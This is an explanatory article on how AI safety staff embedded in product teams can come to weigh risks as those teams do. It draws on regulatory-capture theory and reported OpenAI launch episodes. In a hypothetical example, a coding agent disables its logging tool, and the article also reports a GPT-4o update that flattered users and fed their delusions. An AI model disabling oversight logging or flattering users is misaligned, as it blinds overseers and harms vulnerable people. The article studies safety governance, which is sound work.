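# Capture of embedded safety staff by product teams

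## What is capture, and how does it differ from being persuaded?

AI companies employ people to find out whether a model is dangerous and to make it less so. Some work in a separate safety department, while others work inside the team that builds or ships the model, attend its meetings and work to its launch date. Capture is the risk that safety staff inside the team slowly come to weigh problems as the team does, and stop raising some they would once have raised. The word comes from the study of government regulation, where people have used it loosely for decades.

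Suppose a company plans to release a new model next Thursday. A safety engineer who has spent eighteen months in the model team runs a last round of tests on it as a coding agent. In 4 of 200 runs, the model switches off the logging tool that records its changes. She tells the team, and within an hour a colleague replies that the tool kept crashing in the test environment that week and that a sensible programmer would have switched it off too. She rereads the four transcripts, agrees, and files the result as a minor known issue, and the launch goes ahead.

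Her colleague may well have been right, but the explanation also suited everybody she has lunch with. Nobody could tell from the launch file alone whether she had learned something or given way, and she might not be able to tell either.

### Where safety staff sit, and whom they answer to

The engineer is one of the company's embedded safety staff, who do safety work day to day inside a team that builds or ships a product or model. That team is her host team. The alternative is a central safety function, a group with its own management outside the teams whose work it examines. Companies face the same choice with all kinds of AI staff. *aiSTROM* (2021), a guide to corporate AI strategy, describes a central "hub" that works across departments and "spokes", the business units that develop their own systems.

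Whom someone reports to matters as well as where they sit. In most large companies an employee has a solid-line manager, who decides pay, review and promotion, and may also have a dotted-line manager, who gives professional direction without that power. An engineer who spends every working day with the model team can have a solid line to the head of safety, or a solid line to the product manager and only a dotted line to safety.

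An argument about OpenAI in August 2026 shows how easily people confuse where safety work is done with whom the safety staff report to. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks, and had given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, and that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes both accounts and notes that nobody disputed that the work had been divided among existing teams. The newspaper was largely describing where the work is done, while the company was largely describing whom the staff report to. The reporting line had also changed a month earlier, when OpenAI placed its safety teams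 under Mia Glaese and widened her title to VP of Research and Safety, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which relied on a report in Wired. Safety staff there have a safety manager, who reports to someone also responsible for research.

The risk of capture also depends on what the embedded person does. Embedded staff may build safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons or training data that teach a model to refuse, or they may judge whether a product is safe enough to go ahead. Capture is mostly a problem when they judge. If an engineer who builds a filter adopts her team's deadline, the team still gets a filter, and anyone can measure whether it works. An opinion about whether a product is safe enough is much harder to check. Many engineers do both kinds of work in the same week and end up assessing their own safeguards,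 which would be a problem even if the host team had no influence on them.

### Why companies embed safety staff at all

One reason to have safety staff sit with the product team despite this risk is that they learn about problems early. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". OpenAI had dismissed all three from safety and alignment jobs the week before, so they were arguing a case, but this claim is hard to dispute, since outsiders usually hear about a training run after it has finished. They added that safety staff depend on outside experts to work out what to do about the risks they see.

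OpenAI's managers make a similar argument. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the July reorganisation by saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in model, product and launch decisions, as The Edge Singapore reported. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* also quotes him saying that the company trains models at a much faster cadence, that release cycles have shortened, and that coordinating safety is harder than ever as a result. A central reviewer who needs three weeks is not much use to a team that ships every four. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development when he explained why the Preparedness team's work had gone to existing teams at the end of July, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Both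 executives were defending their own reorganisations, and their statements explain what the company wanted rather than what resulted. Gizmodo also noted that there was no direct evidence that integration is a cover for cutting safety procedures.

There is better evidence on the value of getting involved before a design is settled. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) studied practitioners choosing which AI product ideas their organisation should pursue. Earlier research had found that teams on tight timelines tend to neglect ethical review when it is an extra task. In this study, the practitioners weighed ethical risks alongside commercial goals while comparing several ideas. Ethical risks often dominated the discussion, and the practitioners rejected some ideas mainly because of them. Dropping an idea at that stage wastes an afternoon, whereas everyone involved knows that dropping a trained model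 a week before launch wastes months of work and a great deal of computing.

The last reason for embedding safety staff is access. Engineers will tell a colleague they trust things they would never put in a form for an auditor. *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (2026) followed two teams in a large Norwegian financial organisation through 18 interviews and ten days of observation in each team. The data scientists started as internal consultants and became full members of the innovation team, which then depended less on outsiders and could complete work from start to finish. They were not safety staff, but a safety engineer who joins a team gains access in the same way.

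Practitioners seem to want other arrangements as well as embedding. The people interviewed for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) said that responsible-AI work is helped by arrangements such as roles inside product groups, internal review boards and a way to escalate issues to management. Some also wanted structures that would let outsiders criticise the company's work.

### A definition, and where it comes from

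Capture is a lasting shift in a safety worker's judgements or reports towards the host team's interests, where better information does not explain the shift. A single concession made when tired does not count, because the shift must last. The definition covers both an engineer who sincerely comes to think the logging result is minor and one who still thinks it is serious but reports it as minor. The shift must also favour the host team, so general carelessness is a different problem. The condition about information distinguishes capture from persuasion, and it is by far the hardest part of the definition to check.

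The idea of capture has three sources, which differ in who does the capturing. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted development in the American South. The agency brought local farming interests into its decision-making to win their support, and those interests then shifted its policies in their favour. Selznick used the term co-optation for taking possible opponents into an organisation to head off the threat they pose. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) lists the book as one of his two most-cited works. Embedding safety staff in a product team can likewise shift influence in either direction, because the critic gains a say in the design but also becomes a colleague.

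The forest rangers are a closer match. Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960) has a section on the "capture" of field officers by local populations. The five US Forest Service rangers he studied ran public land far from their superiors, in constant contact with the firms that wanted to exploit it. *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, by Talking About Organizations, summarises the danger as "going native", or caring more about what the locals wanted than about what the Service wanted. The Service therefore moved rangers regularly to other districts and made them keep detailed diaries. This worked, and Kaufman wrote the book largely to explain why such a scattered organisation had held together. The Service kept paying a ranger however friendly he became with the loggers, but an embedded engineer at an AI company whose primary reporting line is to the product manager does not have that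 protection.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler shifted the focus from people to rules. He argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation and benefits from it. One of his examples was state limits on trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. In this account, an industry gets what it wants from the state without anyone having to grow fond of anyone else. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that scholars now treat the article as the founding text on regulatory capture, although it never used that phrase.

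New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a later, tighter definition by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School. They say an industry captures regulation when it repeatedly turns that regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

For embedded staff, the definition of capture has to leave out intent, because a product manager may sincerely want an honest reviewer and still end up with a captured one. The reviewer may come to see herself as a member of the team and its launch as her own (psychologists call this identification), or the launch date may gradually replace the safety goal it was supposed to serve (goal displacement). Leaving out intent makes the definition more realistic, but it also makes capture harder to prove, since there may be no incriminating memo.

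Two other ideas from the debate about regulatory capture apply to safety staff. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, treats capture as a spectrum from weak to strong, and a safety engineer can surely be weakly captured. He also suggests judging the public interest by looking at the statutes and asking whether policy has drifted from them. An AI company's nearest equivalent to a statute is its written safety policy. If that policy requires a full review of any model that evades logging, one can ask whether the engineer still interprets the rule as she did in her first month.

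### What capture is not

If the engineer in the logging example had written that the model should not ship, and the head of product had shipped it anyway, she would have been overruled, not captured. Her judgement and her report would be unchanged, and anyone who investigated later would find her objection in the file. This may be worse for the public than a mild case of capture, but the remedy is different. She would need more authority, and a second opinion would add nothing.

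The engineer might also miss the problem because she had only two days and enough computing for 20 runs instead of 200. If logs are switched off in 2% of runs, she would see no cases about two times in three. She is under-resourced, and reports fewer problems because she has looked at less. A bigger budget would fix that, but it would not fix capture, because a captured reviewer would run more tests and explain away those results too.

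Bribery differs from both persuasion and capture. An engineer who takes money to bury the result knows what it means and hides it, and the deal usually leaves evidence. Capture requires no deal, and the captured person can be completely sincere. A bonus that everyone on the team receives if the model ships on time falls somewhere in between, because it gives the engineer a stake in her verdict even though nobody has bought it.

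The hard case is changing one's mind on good evidence. The colleague's account of the crashing tool is evidence, and an engineer who ignored it would be doing her job badly. But would the same account have satisfied an equally knowledgeable person with no tie to the team? Did anyone check the crash reports, or did the engineer accept the explanation because it was welcome? The legal scholar Engstrom (2013) complained that people use the word capture loosely, without noticing that every such claim rests on a difficult counterfactual. He was writing about regulators, for whom the counterfactual is what policy would have served the public. The engineer's counterfactual is narrower, but nobody can observe it directly either. It is what she would have written about these four transcripts if she had known everything she knows now but worked somewhere else.

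The direction in which a safety engineer's views change is only weak evidence of capture. Real learning should sometimes make a product look less safe, and capture never does, so an engineer whose every change of mind favours the launch deserves a second look. But outsiders may start out far too suspicious, and then honest learning will mostly reassure them too.

### Do embedded staff object less because they know more?

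If the engineer now objects half as often as the central reviewers do, her managers have a good defence of her.

On one view, a fall in objections from embedded safety staff is a sign of success. They understand the system, so they are right to let pass much of what would alarm an outsider. They may know that a failed test was broken, that another filter sits behind the one that failed, or that the feature will never reach the public. They also get real problems fixed early and informally, before anyone has to object, so a person who counts objections will miss these successes. Outside reviewers are blamed for problems they miss but not for launches they delay, so they flag everything to be safe, and the product team eventually stops reading. On this view, a company that treats a fall in objections as capture will replace its embedded staff with people who don't know the system.

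An example with invented figures shows how a captured reviewer differs from a well-informed one. Of 1,000 test results, 100 point to real problems and 900 are harmless. A reviewer's hit rate is the share of real problems she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of harmless results she flags by mistake. An outside reviewer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. A well-informed embedded reviewer has the same hit rate, but her knowledge of the system cuts her false-alarm rate to 10%. A captured reviewer also has a false-alarm rate of 10%, but she catches only half of the real problems.

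| Reviewer | Real problems flagged (of 100) | Harmless cases flagged (of 900) | Total flags | Real problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 80 | 270 | 350 | 20 |
| Embedded, well informed | 80 | 90 | 170 | 20 |
| Embedded, captured | 50 | 90 | 140 | 50 |

Managers usually see only the total number of flags, which falls from 350 to 170 in the good case and to 140 in the bad one. Without the other columns, nobody could tell which drop is healthy and which is alarming. The totals can even be the same. A mildly captured reviewer who flags 60 real problems and 110 harmless cases raises 170 flags, as many as her well-informed colleague, but misses twice as many real problems.

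Checking what share of flags turn out to be right does not help much either in telling capture from persuasion. The share is 23% for the outside reviewer, 47% for the well-informed one, and 36% for the captured one. The captured reviewer therefore looks better than the outsider, and the product team will honestly say that her objections are fewer and better founded.

Signal detection theory describes a reviewer with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well she can tell a real problem from a harmless case, and the threshold is how much evidence she wants before she objects. If her impressions of danger are placed on a scale, harmless cases form a bell curve towards the low end and real problems form another towards the high end, with some overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, and the threshold is the point above which she flags a case. Better information moves the curves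 apart, so she can raise fewer false alarms without missing more real problems. A higher threshold leaves the curves where they are, so she raises fewer false alarms but also catches fewer real problems.

If both curves are normal and equally wide, the hit rate and false-alarm rate determine both sensitivity and the threshold. The function *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations, so 80% becomes 0.84, 50% becomes 0, 30% becomes −0.52 and 10% becomes −1.28. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate). The threshold, written *c*, is minus half the sum of those two *z* values. It is zero midway between the peaks and rises as the reviewer becomes harder to convince.

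The outside reviewer has a *d′* of 1.37 and a *c* of −0.16. The well-informed embedded reviewer has 2.12 and 0.22, so she is better at telling good from bad. The captured reviewer has 1.28 and 0.64, so she tells good from bad about as well as the outsider does but wants far more evidence before she speaks.

Suppose the captured reviewer knows as much as her well-informed colleague, with a *d′* of 2.12, but her threshold for raising a flag is so high that she catches only half of the real problems. Her false-alarm rate drops to 1.7%. She raises about 65 flags in 1,000 cases, and roughly three in four are right. She is the best reviewer in the company by any measure the host team can see, but she still misses 50 real problems.

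A reviewer can be right to require strong evidence before stopping a launch. How much evidence she should require depends on how much harm a missed problem or a delay would do, and a company may openly decide to accept more risk with a harmless product. She is captured when she starts to require more evidence without any such decision, because she has begun to treat the harm from delay as her own.

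### What could tell them apart

Researchers in the older literature on regulation have had trouble showing when capture has occurred. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call the weakness of the evidence an open secret of the field, and quote Richard Posner's complaint from 1974 that empirical research on capture had not been systematic. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* reports that scholars have not found an objective way to identify capture, since the usual definitions rest on a value judgement about the public interest. Embedded safety staff are easier to study in one respect, because a reviewer gives verdicts on many separate cases, and at least some of those verdicts will turn out to be right or wrong.

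The most direct check is a blind second review, in which somebody outside the host team judges the same file without seeing the first verdict or the launch date. The file has to include the background that the embedded reviewer had, such as the crash reports for the logging tool. Otherwise the second reviewer would be in the same position as the company's outside reviewer, with the 30% false-alarm rate. The second reviewer also has to look at cases that the first one cleared, because that is where missed problems are. In the example, the well-informed reviewer clears 830 cases, 20 of them wrongly, and the captured one clears 860, 50 of them wrongly. A perfect second reviewer who re-read 100 cleared cases from each would expect to find two or three missed problems from the well-informed reviewer and about six from the captured one. Chance alone could easily produce that gap, so a company would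 need several hundred re-reviews, or a set of planted cases whose answers it already knows.

Later incidents are another source of evidence. If cases the engineer cleared keep causing trouble after launch, her hit rate was too low, whatever her reasons. The great advantage of this evidence is that it doesn't depend on another person's opinion. But it arrives late, and many real problems never cause a visible incident. It is also nearly useless for measuring false alarms, because when an objection stops a launch, nobody finds out whether the model would have done any harm. Nor do incidents reveal motive, since an under-resourced reviewer can miss the same problems.

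The closest comparison to Engstrom's counterfactual is between one person's judgments before and after a transfer. An engineer who moves from the model team to the central safety function keeps her knowledge for at least some months, but her ties to the team's deadline and managers weaken much sooner. If she objected less because she knew more, she should still judge the team's cases as she did before. If she suddenly finds them more worrying, her knowledge is a poor explanation for why she objected less. Raw counts of objections before and after the move would be misleading, since the models change and the new job brings different cases. A better test would be to have her judge a shuffled set of old files, including some she had cleared herself. She may remember her old verdicts and defend them, which would hide some capture. People also seldom move at random, and an engineer who asks for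 a transfer because she is unhappy with the team may have been the least captured person in it.

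## How do launch dates and product metrics replace the safety goal?

In the logging example, the engineer had to decide what four transcripts meant. A launch date can affect her work earlier, by changing what she looks for. If she never runs the test that would have revealed a problem, she has nothing to explain away and can honestly report that everything she checked was fine.

Robert Michels described something similar in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book on political parties. He asked why a few officials ended up running socialist movements that preached equality. Workers needed an organisation because each of them was powerless alone, and a large organisation needed full-time staff. Members who had joined to bring about socialism then came to treat the organisation as if it contained the revolution. Even the radicals were willing to give up democracy when it hindered the organisation,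 because they saw organisation as the only way to achieve socialism. Salaries probably contributed to this shift. Of the 141 students at the German party's training school in 1910–11, 101 either already worked for the movement or got a job in it straight afterwards.

Robert Merton named this process "displacement of goals" in his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, which focused on the individual official. A bureaucracy needs its staff to follow rules reliably, so it trains them to do so and rewards them for it, until they care about the rules for their own sake and apply them even when doing so defeats the rules' purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had not lived in the country for five continuous years, even though he had been away serving on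 an American expedition in Antarctica.

Merton's officials were too strict, but a safety engineer who treats a list of tests as they treated their rules can easily be too lenient, because a hazard that is not on the list gets through.

### From "is it safe?" to "did it pass?"

When the engineer joins the model team, her task is to find out whether the model is dangerous. The team plans its work by the quarter, so the manager asks her to add hers to the plan, and she writes "complete safety evaluation by 14 March". The entry is sensible, since without it the team would probably forget to leave her time. But she meets this goal if she finishes the evaluation by 14 March, whatever she finds.

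She then has to decide what a complete evaluation includes. The launch date rules out anything slow, such as tracking for three months how people's behaviour changes as they use the model. So she chooses tests that produce a number within a day or two, such as the share of weapons questions the model refuses. She also sets the pass marks in advance, which is good practice because colleagues can dispute an impression more easily than a number.

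From then on, people ask her whether the model passed. At first everyone remembers that the tests cover only the twelve hazards someone thought of. A year later, half the team has joined since the list was written, and people use "safe" to mean that the model passed the tests for all twelve.

Embedded safety staff spend less and less time on open-ended search, which means trying things that aren't on any list and following up odd answers. Nobody can say when such a search will end, and an afternoon that turns up nothing leaves them with little to show for it. If they do find a problem, it may be a week before launch, when it makes work for everyone.

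The blind second review described earlier would not catch a hazard that nobody had looked for, because the second reviewer would read the same file and agree with every verdict in it. Someone would have to do a new search of the model to find it.

Whether this is capture depends on why she stopped searching. If her manager leaves her no time to search, she is under-resourced. If she has the time but spends it on the twelve boxes because the team celebrates them, her judgement of what is worth checking has shifted towards the team's interests, which fits the definition of capture.

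### Dividing a forty-hour week

An engineer may also cut back her search without changing her mind about anything, because the rest of her work earns more credit. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Earlier models had mostly asked how to make people work harder at a single task. Theirs gave the worker several tasks that compete for the same hours, so that rewarding one also draws attention away from the others. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, argue that teachers will drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

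Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a building contractor is closer to an AI model launch. A homeowner wants the work finished on time, but she also wants courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, and she can measure only the date. Builders often cause misery by finishing late, yet home-repair contracts seldom include a bonus for punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the bonus would draw the contractor's attention away from everything else. In their analysis, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus. To prove this, they assume that the job is worthless if the contractor ignores what the homeowner can't measure. That assumption is too strong for most software, but perhaps not for an AI model that might help someone build a weapon.

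A simpler example, with invented figures, shows the effect on the engineer. She has 40 hours a week. She spends *h₁* of them on measured launch work, such as running the listed tests and writing the launch file, and *h₂* on searching for hazards that are on no list. At her review she receives credit of

*a*√*h₁* + *b*√*h₂*

where *a* is the weight her reviewer gives to launch work and *b* the weight he gives to hazard search. The square roots mean that the first hours on either task earn more than the later ones. She gets the most credit when one more hour would earn the same on either task, which happens when *a*/√*h₁* = *b*/√*h₂*. Rearranged, that gives *h₁*/*h₂* = (*a*/*b*)².

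If the two weights are equal, she spends 20 hours on each task. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the ratio is nine to one, so she spends 36 hours on launch work and 4 on hazard search. The reviewer may care a great deal about hazards and still give the search a low weight, because he can see a finished launch file but can't see the careful work behind a search that found nothing.

So far we have assumed that the engineer cares only about credit. But many people take safety jobs because they worry about AI, and such an engineer values the search for hazards regardless of what her reviewer thinks of it. If that value is *c*√*h₂*, the weight on hazard search becomes *b* + *c*.

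| Weight on launch work (*a*) | Weight on hazard search (*b*) | Her own conviction (*c*) | Hours on launch work | Hours on hazard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 27.7 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 32 | 8 |

Even moderate conviction triples the time she spends searching, from 4 hours to about 12, and stronger conviction restores the even split. But if a big launch doubles the weight the company puts on launch work, her search time falls to 8 hours, even though she cares just as much.

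The engineer in this example also loses fairly little credit by acting on her convictions. With weights of 3 and 1, she earns 17.9 units of credit if she splits her week evenly, instead of the maximum of 20. She might hardly notice the loss of about a tenth in a company that pays everyone much the same, but it could keep her from being promoted in one that ranks its staff against each other.

The example assumes that she knows the weights, that her hours are fixed, and that neither task helps with the other. The last assumption is often wrong, since routine tests sometimes turn up surprises, as they did with the logging tool. The example also ignores any blame she might later get for missing a hazard. Its result depends on the square roots. If each hour earned the same credit, an engineer without conviction would drop the search entirely as soon as launch work earned slightly more.

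Holmstrom and Milgrom allowed for conviction by assuming that people enjoy work up to a point, and that teachers would teach some thinking skills without extra pay. A worker on a fixed wage is then willing to divide her time as her employer asks. On this view, a company that wants 20 hours of hazard search can reward launches less heavily and ask for those hours, without having to measure the work. It can also give the measurable tasks to one person and the unmeasurable ones to another, which would usually mean separating building work from judging work.

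The evidence behind the model comes mainly from other trades. Electronics companies, for example, tended to employ their own salespeople rather than independent agents on commission when it was hard to measure what each person sold. That suggests companies understand the problem when they design sales jobs, but it is little evidence of how much a safety engineer's attention shifts. In an example closer to safety, Holmström (2016) said in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that he thought BP's pressure on its exploration arm to be more aggressive was probably one cause of the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. A slight delay in repairing a backup system seems to carry almost no risk, so people under pressure accept it.

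### Testing GPT-4o in a week

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It was the first big test of the company's new protocol for catastrophic risks, which the Preparedness team ran. That July, the Washington Post reported (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that some safety staff had felt pressed to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One of the Post's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers fitted the evaluations into a single week.

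OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said the company had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and promised more time in future. A member of the Preparedness team, whom the Post did not name, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". His team had practised beforehand and had evaluators standing by in several cities. In April, the team had also agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming.

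The fallback deserves more credit than it usually gets. Testers need to be very sure of their findings if they can stop a new version only by cancelling the launch. With an older version ready, they could have rejected the new one and the party could still have gone ahead. But the plan did not address hazards that would have taken more than a week to find.

In a later account of the episode, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported that teams had nine days for testing and worked more than 20 hours a day. According to their source, the safety teams pleaded for more time with Murati, then chief technology officer. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date could not move. OpenAI wanted to launch the day before Google's developer conference. The testing was not fully finished or verified at launch, although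 preliminary results indicated that the model was safe.

The same source said that a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion, the risk that a model could talk people into false beliefs, instead of OpenAI's "medium" rating. The company had said it would not release a model with a high rating. OpenAI told Kahn and colleagues that a flaw in the later tests had produced the higher scores, and that only its safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. The flaw may well have been real, but it would be better to settle such a question before a launch.

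If these accounts are right, OpenAI's leaders put a launch date ahead of the testers' judgement of how long they needed. The accounts do not show capture, because the testers asked for more time and were overruled. The Preparedness team was also a central safety function rather than an embedded one. The anonymous team member who defended the week might have been captured, or might have known that the tests took a week. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, came closer to describing capture. He said on a podcast that he had noticed a pattern of rushed safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date", a complaint that AI ethics staff at other companies have also made. But that pattern may only mean that managers kept giving people too little time.

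### The update that users liked

A year later, OpenAI made the wrong decision despite having plenty of test results. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later published an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

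Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those of other users, also looked good. Some of the experts who chat with each new model said that this one "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems. Managers had to weigh the good test results against the experts' vague concerns, and they launched because users had liked the update. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

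The A/B test was especially poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signals, and it believes this helped make the model more agreeable. It then judged the result partly by the same kind of ratings. If people enjoy flattery, a model that flatters them will do well in such a test. A short test also misses harm that builds slowly. In its first post on the episode, which a user copied to the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

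Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article that describes how usage metrics became so influential. When Nick Turley, later the head of ChatGPT, began tracking usage in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. The version that won the A/B test, known internally as HH, did well on this measure.

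OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. If the employees are right, managers set aside a specific warning, which is harder to excuse than ignoring a feeling. Either way, managers gave the metrics more weight than the judgement of the people who knew the model's manner best. As in 2024, this is poor evidence of capture, because those people kept their judgement and voiced it. But embedded staff learn from such episodes which objections count. A tester who has seen a good A/B result override her unease may not mention it next time, and that would be how capture starts.

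OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to treat bad behaviour, such as deception or an unhealthy personality, as a reason to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence against the model was an expert's impression.

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped a model over safety concerns, the Otago Daily Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), a roundup of the coverage by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, identifies the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, and mentions concerns that researchers had raised. So researchers at the same company could still stop a planned launch by objecting to it.

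### When a shared metric helps

One could also conclude from the 2025 episode that OpenAI had too few metrics. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's main lesson was that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A product manager can dismiss an engineer's unease, but if the engineer gets a sycophancy score onto the list of launch requirements, the whole team has to care about it. In terms of the worked example, she has then moved part of her hazard search into the work that earns three times the credit. Embedded staff are well placed to do this because they know which numbers the team looks at.

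There is some evidence that OpenAI's work on sycophancy and on users in distress has helped. After months of this work, the company released GPT-5 in August 2025. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI, which had not previously searched conversations for signs of distress, also began to estimate how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and arrived at 0.07%, or about 560,000 people.

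A shared metric helps only if a better score means less of the hazard. Holmström cites Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers daily on how many products they sold to each customer. As the targets rose, some managers opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Their numbers improved, but the accounts earned the bank almost nothing and eventually cost it $185 million in penalties. An AI team can make the same mistake without meaning to. If it tests for sycophancy one reply at a time, it can train the model until every reply passes and still miss that the chatbot draws someone into a delusion over several weeks. The head of the Stanford lab said that GPT-5 still failed to detect harmful patterns over longer conversations.

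Usage is an even worse guide. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so the study does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, but a team cannot treat rising usage as a sign that its users are well. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, which is probably true for most people. In October 2025, with the safer model in place, Turley told staff that it wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

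Nobody can be sure in advance that a score tracks a hazard, but a company can check it against later incidents and the impressions of people who spend hours with the model. When the score conflicts with either, as it did in April 2025, the engineer should suspect the score and look for what it misses. That search is also unmeasured work, and she will have to find time for it in the weeks before a launch.

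## What changes when the product manager controls the safety engineer's review?

A safety engineer who spends the last days before a launch looking for unlisted hazards needs a reviewer who will give her credit for that work. The head of safety probably understands the value of a search that found nothing, but a product manager has a conflict of interest because the engineer he is reviewing might delay his launch.

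A safety engineer's career dependence is the degree to which the host team's managers control her pay, review, promotion or job. Many people contribute to a review in a large technology firm, so this dependence is usually partial, whether or not the product manager is her solid-line manager.

### Where the product manager's opinion gets in

The review routine is similar across firms. Once or twice a year the engineer describes in writing what she did and what difference it made, and a few colleagues comment on her work. Her solid-line manager reads this, proposes a rating, and meets the managers of other teams to compare proposals. This step, called calibration, is meant to stop a generous manager from giving everyone top marks. In some firms the managers also have to rank their people or fit the ratings to a set distribution, so one engineer can move up only if another moves down. The rating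 decides her bonus and often her share grant. For a promotion she usually needs a separate written case, supported by senior colleagues, that she already works at the higher level.

Even if the safety engineer reports to the head of safety and the product manager has no formal say, her closest colleagues are still on the product team. Most of the comments in her review therefore come from people who share the product manager's launch date. The head of safety may have fifteen engineers on as many teams and rarely sees her at work, so he asks the product manager how she is doing. If another manager says at calibration that she is hard to work with, the head of safety can't easily answer. She also needs evidence of impact to be promoted, and a successful launch is much easier to show than an accident she prevented.

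These changes can happen without malice. A product manager may be giving accurate feedback when he writes that the safety engineer raised three late issues, all of which turned out to be minor.

There is some evidence that pleasing the right people helps a career. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011), a paper on flattery towards corporate leaders, cites field studies that link ingratiation to better performance evaluations, higher pay and faster advancement. These are correlations, and people who are good at flattery may also be good at other parts of the job. Keeping quiet about a test result also differs from flattery. But the studies make it hard to believe that reviews measure only the work.

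### When is it worth speaking up?

A simple rule shows how career dependence might affect what a safety engineer reports. Suppose she has found a problem, and let *L* be the career loss she would suffer for reporting it if the product manager alone decided her review. The loss could be dismissal or, as it was for some Boeing engineers, a poor review. Let *λ* be the manager's actual share of control over the review, from 0 to 1. Her loss from reporting is then *λL*.

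Silence costs her something too. It troubles her conscience by an amount *v*, which measures her conviction. There is also a chance *q* that the problem later comes to light and people trace it back to her, and then she suffers blame *B*. She reports the problem if

*v* + *qB* > *λL*

With the invented figures *v* = 5, *q* = 0.05, *B* = 100 and *L* = 20, the safety engineer's expected loss is 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 10 if she stays silent and 20*λ* if she reports. She reports only if *λ* is below one half. Being blamed would be five times as bad for her as the worst the product manager can do, but its probability is only 0.05, so it adds just 5 to her expected loss from silence.

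| Situation | *v* | *qB* | *L* | She reports if *λ* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.50 |
| The chance of later blame is 1%, not 5% | 5 | 1 | 20 | 0.30 |
| She is only half sure that the problem is real | 2.5 | 2.5 | 20 | 0.25 |
| She has an even chance of leaving before it comes to light | 5 | 2.5 | 20 | 0.375 |
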